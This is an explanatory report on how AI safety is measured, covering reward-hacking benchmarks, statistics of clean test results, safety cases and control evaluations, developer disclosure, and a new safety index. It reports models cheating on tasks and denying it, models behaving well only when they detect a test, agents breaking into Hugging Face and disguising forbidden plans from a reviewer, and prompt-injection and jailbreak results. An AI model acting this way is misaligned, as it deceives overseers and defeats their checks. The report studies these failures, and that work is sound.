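| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four downloadable models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

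Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. The rates at the top are therefore too uncertain to rank precisely. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

These rates can be compared only roughly with capability. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the models that cheated least, and it scored about twice as high as the other models in Anthropic's comparison on freelance projects. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5.

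This hints that cheating declines with capability, but a fixed set of tasks favours capable models, which can finish more of the tasks honestly and so have less reason to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only as long as the model can find an honest solution.

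If that is right, the cheating rate in actual use may not fall at all, because people give more capable agents harder work. It would also help explain a much worse result from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models also cheat in more sophisticated ways, according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. A more capable model might therefore get a lower rate partly because its cheating is harder to detect.

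Some cheating can be prevented without changing the model. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, and the models still completed as many tasks. A company that deploys agents can make such changes whichever model it buys.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

Models also differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is roughly the share of those on which it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

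This definition separates candour from knowledge, much as the better calibration measure does. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | False | "I don't know" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable | 400 | 150 | 450 | 25% |
| More knowledgeable | 900 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The second model gives far fewer false answers, so it is better for someone who never checks them. But when it can't answer a question correctly, it nearly always gives a made-up answer. Someone who wants to know when to call an expert may prefer the first model. The second model would score much higher under right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing, so a developer would have no reason to change it.

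Which of two models is safer depends on how people use them, so even perfect measurements of both wouldn't settle whether safety had risen with capability.

### Capability or the developer's effort

Capability and safety can be correlated across released models even if capability has no effect on safety. Suppose one company invests heavily in safeguards and another doesn't. The first company's two models score 60 and 70 on capability, and 90 and 85 on safety. The second company's score 40 and 50 on capability, and 50 and 45 on safety. Across all four models, the correlation between capability and safety is about 0.83, but within each company the more capable model is less safe. The first company could have produced both stronger models and better safeguards because it had more money and staff.

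The current rankings fit the idea that developers' choices matter a great deal. Different versions of Grok came last in F5's flagship comparison and FAR.AI's, and second to last in Gray Swan's test of cheating. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on matters such as governance and preparation for serious failures. In summer 2026 it gave Grok's developer, xAI, an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), while Anthropic came first with 2.66 and OpenAI second with 2.28. The grades also take account of harms that a company's models have caused, so they are not an independent measure of effort.

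Effort on one problem doesn't necessarily help with another. Gemini 4 models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best when Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Argon, 2.5% for Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training meant to improve one quality, such as privacy or safety, consistently made others worse.

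Public comparisons also include only the models that companies chose to release. FAR.AI mentions a company that delayed a launch until it had stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. If companies hold back their most capable models until the safeguards are ready, those models will look safer than they would have without that work, and outsiders could see an association between capability and safety that partly reflects these release decisions.

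A developer could separate the two explanations more directly by giving several sizes of one model the same safety training, testing each on tasks matched in difficulty to that size, and then repeating the experiment with more safety training. Comparing the sizes would show the effect of capability, and comparing the two rounds would show the effect of the extra training.

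## What passing a safety test can and cannot establish

Comparing two models can show that one is safer than the other. To decide on a release, a developer also needs to know whether the model fails rarely enough for its intended use. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 safety trials and the model passes every one.

### What a clean test rules out

If the trials are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is

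(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely. It is about

3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 1,000 trials | Failures in 100 million uses |
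|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 100 |

The clean result all but rules out a failure rate of 1%. But a model that would fail 10,000 times a day would still pass such a test nine times out of ten. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

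The true failure rate may be well below the bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a more direct forecast for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *m* will also be free of failures is *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). A model that has passed 1,000 trials has a 50% chance of passing the next 1,000, a 10% chance of passing the next 9,000, and about one chance in 100,000 of getting through 100 million uses.

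Someone who already had good reason to trust the model would be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those earlier reasons, not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer must more or less believe the system has those odds before the test begins.

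### Repeated and reworded questions

The rule assumes that trials are independent. Running 100 prompts ten times each produces 1,000 results, but if the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they count as only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.3%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer repeated and reworded questions. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with one original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model was right on all 16 attempts, four for each question.

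Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave the right answer on 95.6% of attempts. Each group contained four close variants of a question, each tried four times. If those 16 attempts had been independent, Carbon would have got all of them right in about 49% of groups. It did so in 80.5%, because it tended to get the same questions wrong every time. It answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly on all four attempts. If the four questions in each group had been unrelated, that rate would imply a perfect score in 77% of groups, which is close to the actual 80.5%. A failure on one question was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would fail a close variant.

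This suggests that safety testers learn more from a hundred new wordings than from a hundred repeats. It also suggests how a small failure rate can add up when a user keeps trying. If a model answers a dangerous request 2% of the time, and each new wording is an independent try, a user who tries 16 wordings has a 28% chance of getting at least one answer. However, Kelly and colleagues tested elementary skills, not safety. They also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their error rates don't carry over to easy questions in general. People aren't perfectly reliable either, and a single person answered about 91% of the original questions correctly.

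### Attackers, other users and repaired software

The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a result from one setting to estimate reliability in another.

This assumption fails for deliberate attackers. Suppose a model gives instructions for building a weapon only when the request contains one odd string of characters. The string might never occur in a billion ordinary conversations, so three million trials could easily miss it. An attacker who finds the string will put it in every request, so the failure rate for that attacker is 100%. A better measure of resistance to attack is how much effort it takes to find a method that works. For example, FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58.

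Developers usually repair the failures they find, so the earlier clean trials were run on a slightly different system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most common faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system, where engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A team that keeps blocking newly found jailbreaks may well see the same pattern.

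### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

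Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing a single unit would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

The calculation changes for a system that rarely receives inputs in use, because testers may be able to run those inputs much faster. The wait falls to about 1.3 years if the system handles one input a day and testers can run ten a second. Language models are also easy to test in bulk, because many copies can run at once. A large developer could run three million short conversations, though three million day-long agent tasks would be much harder.

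Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that cheaper computers had made far more testing possible, but pointed out that doubts about the test equipment and the grader then matter more. Suppose a program grades three million responses and wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. People then have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find perhaps three real failures. If the program never recognises a certain kind of harm, three million clean results are no evidence that the responses are free of it.

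### Driverless cars

A developer of driverless cars has collected evidence on this scale. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to do this.

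*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers might need to drive self-driving cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and that test-driving could not provide this evidence before the cars went on sale. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles at the time.

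Ten years later, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with at least a serious injury, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three instead of 58. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

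Deaths are still too rare to analyze the same way. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's requirement. The conclusion that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths depends on assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths too. This is reasonable, but the mileage alone doesn't prove it. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the data, also noted that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

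Waymo could gather these miles only by putting cars on the road without a driver, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would come after release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had re-examined their problem argues that it is more realistic to ask how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already have. Engineers start with some confidence because nobody would develop such a car without many precautions. But the researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

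An AI developer could likewise count minor failures, which are common enough to measure, and draw conclusions about grave ones. This works only if both have the same causes. That is plausible when both are careless mistakes by a coding agent, but much less plausible when the minor failure is a factual error and the grave one is helping with a biological weapon.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

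Yu and colleagues found the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by searching preprints and papers from the main machine learning, language and ethics conferences for words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming". They coded the benchmarks in batches. After about 160, they stopped finding new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sound way to identify kinds of weakness, but the sample isn't random, so the percentages are a rougher guide to safety benchmarks in general.

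Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers prepared in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, for instance by generating jailbreaks automatically. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A clean result on most safety benchmarks is therefore evidence only about failures that someone had already thought of. 68% of the benchmarks test a single exchange, so they would miss harmful behaviour that a user draws out of a model over a long conversation.

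Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Just 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of these give a principled reason for their levels. Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues report that benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval, so a reader who sees a 2% failure rate can't tell whether the true rate could be 1% or 5%.

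These habits extend beyond safety research. For the Oxford Internet Institute review, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but the shortage of statistics is too large for that to change the conclusion.

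### From a refusal rate to harmful answers

Yu and colleagues also show how to bring a test result closer to real-world risk. They multiply a model's failure rate by the share of real requests that are of the same kind:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, the results are:

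| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 100% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Hate and toxicity | 93.3% | 0.14% | 9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.7% | 0.79% | 121 |
| Sexual content | 82.6% | 5.93% | 1,032 |

The model refused violent and sexual requests at almost the same rate, but it would answer more than eight times as many sexual requests because people make them more often.

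The zero for self-harm is too optimistic. The self-harm refusal rates that Yu and colleagues list for 20 models are all multiples of 1/90, so the benchmark probably has 90 such prompts. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 90 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 3.3%, which would mean up to 1.7 answers to self-harm prompts per 100,000 requests. A service with 100 million requests a day would then give up to about 1,700 such answers a day to people who may be in danger.

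Yu and colleagues offer the method as a way to estimate rough orders of magnitude. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, most of which a language model wrote. WildChat's users may also not be typical. The method counts answers without weighing how much harm each one does.

A second calculation is meant to account for severity. It estimates that copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users around $10,000 a year. This figure is the product of the failure rate, the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and a typical damages award of about $31,600. But the expected loss depends on the average award, which a few enormous awards raise far above the typical one. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an average of about $400,000,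 and the estimate should be about 13 times higher. Rare, severe cases can thus make up most of a risk, and a pass-or-fail score leaves them out.

### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

A low score on a test of some dangerous skill may mean only that the testers failed to get the model to show it. Settings alone can make a large difference. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 attempts right in 8% of groups when it answered without reasoning first, and in 45% when it reasoned at length. Extra training can also reveal an ability, as when a small Pythia model learned to beat guessing on MMLU. Testers are less likely to miss a skill if they give the model tools, worked examples and further training before the test, but a failure shows only that the methods they tried didn't reveal it. Low scores can also stop being reassuring quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we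 evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, about two months after researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of biology skills, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, compared with 79% for human experts.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case extra trials may add very little evidence. Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects 99% of them. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials then provide evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it detects every test, the trials set no bound. This is a practical concern with reward-seeking models, because they act on predictions of what a grader will reward. Testers can copy real use more closely or examine behaviour after release, but they can't easily confirm that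 a model has not detected a test.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case can support a stronger claim than any of its tests could alone. Take a coding system that repairs customers' software. After 3,000 clean trials, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it writes a harmful patch in at most one task in 1,000. Suppose an automatic monitor then misses 1% of harmful patches, and the engineer who reads them next also misses 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, a harmful patch gets through in at most

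1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

tasks. Testing the whole arrangement directly would have taken 30 million clean trials.

The nuclear industry has long used similar reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. To reach a lower risk, they had to add separate means of protection.

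Redwood Research applies this approach to AI in what it calls control evaluations. The testers assume the model is trying to defeat the safeguards, and people, often helped by AI, play the part of the model and look for a way through. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood compares this to a bank, which expects a few dishonest tellers and arranges its work so they can't easily steal. In the coding example, the testers would drop the first factor and treat every patch as harmful. This gives a weaker bound of 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaved in the original 3,000 trials.

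Critics can challenge each of these figures separately, for example by asking how the developer knows that the engineer misses only 1%. But they need to see the case to do this, and developers often publish only part of their safety results.

### Where a safety case depends on judgement

The multiplication above is accurate only if the safeguards fail independently. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Experiments showed some improvement, but much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

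Harmful patches could cause the same problem. Suppose 2% of them are so subtle that the monitor and the engineer each miss half, while both catch all the rest. Each safeguard still misses 1% overall. Together, though, they miss

2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%

of harmful patches, or 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the final risk is 50 times higher than the developer calculated. To show directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to plant 30,000 realistic harmful patches and see the safeguards catch every one.

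Doubt about a basic assumption can matter even more than the test results. The coding system is supposed to work on an isolated copy of the code. If the developer is only 99% sure that the copy is isolated, a cautious analyst would follow Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion and count the remaining 1% as failure. That 1% is far larger than one in 10 million, so more testing of the patches would hardly change the total estimated chance of failure. The 99% is itself a judgment, and two competent engineers may well disagree about it.

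A developer's good record helps less than one might hope. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a method will succeed again after n successes in a row is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After five safe releases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the next release will be safe. The rule assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each model is much more capable than the last.

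Researchers disagree about whether to use such numbers at all. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think assigning probabilities to design faults invites self-delusion. Roel Dobbe, whom Yu and colleagues cite, argues that failures in AI systems arise from complicated interactions between people and technology, which the usual methods of calculating risk don't capture. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that without probabilities nobody can say which of two sets of good practices gives better assurance. Their argument is persuasive for comparing parts of a case, as with the two safeguards, but less so for calculating a precise total, because the least certain factor may be a guess.

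Yu and colleagues also cite Touzet and colleagues (2025), who say that a safety case can't replace risk modelling because it doesn't aim to estimate how likely or severe each harm is. A developer could argue convincingly that a coding system won't damage data without considering that it might leak passwords. Noticing such an omission takes imagination and knowledge of how people use the system.

In August 2024 Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. According to Transformer, tests of safeguards were still rudimentary and had no common standard. Aviation has faced a similar gap for decades. The authorities that certify airliners found no reliable way to measure the probability of software errors, so their guidelines prescribe good development practices. Littlewood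 and Strigini object that following good practice doesn't show that a system has reached the required level. They say that when a developer can't show this, society can either forgo the system or accept a less demanding requirement for its first years of use, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

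## What developers publish, and attempts to make safety a target

Critics can challenge a safety case only if the developer publishes the evidence behind it. Developers publish many capability results, mostly on the same few tests, so outsiders can compare them, but each company largely picks its own safety tests.

### Two tables from the AI Index

Stanford HAI's 2026 index compares what the developers of seven well-known models reported. One table covers nine capability tests, including MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The other covers nine tests of safety and responsibility, such as BBQ for social bias, HarmBench for security and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. These are the numbers of tests on which each developer gave a result:

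| Model | Capability tests (of 9) | Safety and responsibility tests (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The index slightly overstates how common capability reporting is when it calls it nearly universal among leading developers, since four of the seven models account for 30 of the 36 results. But developers reported far more capability results than safety results overall, and none reported more on safety than on capability.

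The 8% depends partly on which nine tests the table includes, and a different list might have raised it somewhat. BBQ, a test of bias, dates from 2021, and a developer that had switched to a newer one would get no credit for it. Cybench measures hacking skill and WMDP measures knowledge useful for weapons, so a high score on either is a warning sign.

A longer list of safety tests would not have helped much, because developers already had many to choose from. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They tried to create a common standard by running five safety benchmarks on 24 models themselves. The AI Index tables, which cover models from 2025, suggest that developers did not adopt a common standard.

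Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells don't show that companies are ignoring safety. Developers run internal tests, hire people to attack their models and check for misaligned behaviour. They often describe this work in a system card, a document that reports the tests they ran on a model. But internal tests can't be compared across companies, and outsiders usually can't repeat them.

Organisations that publish independent rankings have also concentrated mostly on reasoning, programming and mathematics, partly because some safety qualities depend on the setting. A measure of fairness designed for hiring software, for example, may make no sense in a hospital. That reason doesn't apply to jailbreak resistance, which testers can measure in much the same way for every model, yet developers differ widely in whether and how they report it.

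### The fall in transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six companies scored lower than the year before: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. New entrants therefore can't explain the whole fall, but harder questions might explain the smaller drops. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including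 Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

The fall from 58 to 40 is weak evidence about safety reporting, because only ten of the 100 questions concern a model's risks and the measures its developer built in against them. Others cover topics such as water use and the company's organisation chart. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't judge how much contamination affected the scores.

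### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers could make up for some of this if they had enough time with a model before its release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests even in the time they have. Under the 3 ÷ n rule, running fewer trials limits how low a failure rate they can demonstrate.

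Good tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames many of these problems on access being voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies whose products they examine. The explanation is plausible, but the article does not report how many testers have lost time or how much they lost.

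According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26. It delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. The testers therefore had 18 days in all, but only a week with the updated versions. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

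Even so, their work led OpenAI to change the model. OpenAI uses both safeguards in the model itself and separate classifiers, programs that look for dangerous biological content. When SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers turned off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test. The versions with full safeguards had already refused them all, so the change added a second layer of protection.

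A perfect score so soon after the testers reported the problem is hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have fixed the general weakness or mainly the kind of request in the test. A second set of questions that OpenAI did not know about could help show which, but it would take time to prepare and run.

### Using rankings to reward safety

If leaderboards can draw thousands of researchers into improving image recognition, they might do the same for safety. Supporters point out that most branches of machine learning have long had shared benchmarks, while safety research has had few. A good safety benchmark would let researchers show that one method works better than another and earn recognition for it. Regulators could base requirements on the benchmark, and customers could use it to choose between products.

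Supporters of safety benchmarks don't expect companies to build enough of them unprompted. A company that pays for one also provides it to its competitors, and may then rank last on it. Supporters therefore want safety researchers and people who work on AI policy to start building and promoting benchmarks themselves.

The transparency index provides some evidence that companies will disclose more when they are ranked. The average score rose by 21 points between the first edition in October 2023 and the second in May 2024. When the researchers asked companies for reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. But the improvement did not last, and by 2025 the large developers had settled in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

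First place in a capability ranking helps to sell a model. A safety ranking may have a similar effect if buyers care about what it measures. For example, a bank choosing a customer service system has good reason to pay for resistance to prompt injection, but less reason to pay for a lower risk that a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon, since most of that benefit goes to other people. Safety rankings are therefore likely to work best for failures that hurt the customer.

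The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes another approach and grades whole companies. According to eWeek, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and no company got more than a C+. Such a grade is harder to raise by training a model on the right questions. But the experts rely on public documents and companies' own survey answers, so a well-written policy could improve a grade before anyone knows whether the company follows it.

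### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety ranking to go with its widely used capability rankings. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the ranking measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

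The index combines five tests. Four are public, and the firm wrote the fifth to see whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques. The final score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Suppose refusals count twice as much, a weight chosen here only for illustration:

score = (2 × refusal rate + answer rate) ÷ 3

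| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Helpful | 80% | 95% | 85 |
| Cautious | 99% | 70% | 89 |

The cautious model ranks first even though it refuses to help three in ten people with a legitimate question. That may well be justified when the topic is chemical weapons, but refusing a question about self-harm could leave a worried parent without advice.

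Artificial Analysis chose to start its index with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference because people disagree about the right answer, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. It lists sycophancy, deception and malicious use of software tools for later versions. Without a sycophancy test, the index could not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

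The largest omission is the behaviour of agents. The announcement mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI itself had set, and a model's readiness to refuse a criminal's request has little bearing on that. The firm calls this version of the index a starting point, but a buyer who reads only the name "Safety Index" could easily assume that it covers more.

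Several problems from earlier sections could affect the score. A developer could train on the four public tests or on close imitations of them, and the model might learn to recognise the style of a test question instead of the danger in a request. A developer could also try many settings of its safety filter and keep the one with the best score. The firm's own adversarial test gives some protection, but it uses common techniques that developers can practise against. Gray Swan limits this kind of tuning on its safety tracker by keeping the questions private, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the cost of a successful attack.

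The comparison between open and closed models also needs care. The firm tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer has added. It runs downloadable models on its own computers without such filters, which is reasonable because a determined attacker would do the same. The ranking therefore compares finished services with unfiltered models. It may also make the downloadable models look safer than they are, because an attacker who has downloaded one can train it to stop refusing.

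The index is still useful, though it is better at identifying bad models than at showing that the top-ranked one is safe. A model that answers most requests for help with a cyberattack has an obvious fault, and publishing that fact puts pressure on its developer.

### Automated researchers

Developers may or may not be able to raise safety scores quickly once they want to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to AI agents, choosing ten failures that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and hallucination. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model.

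In each cycle, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or using test data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result where the other four agents could read it.

Each failure had three to five tests for the agents to climb. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

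share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half of the gap to 1. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three shares and takes the cube root. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.37 and the geometric mean gives 0.29. If one share is zero, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't win by improving the model's scores on two tests and ignoring the third. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

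The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test that the agents did not know about. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations. When the agents had only one test to optimise against, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training a model on cases like the test produced little general improvement.

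For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's other abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair contest. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck. The more useful finding may be that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

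The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, a mild but deliberate form of Goodhart's law. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it repeated a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers could count only the cheating their monitor detected.

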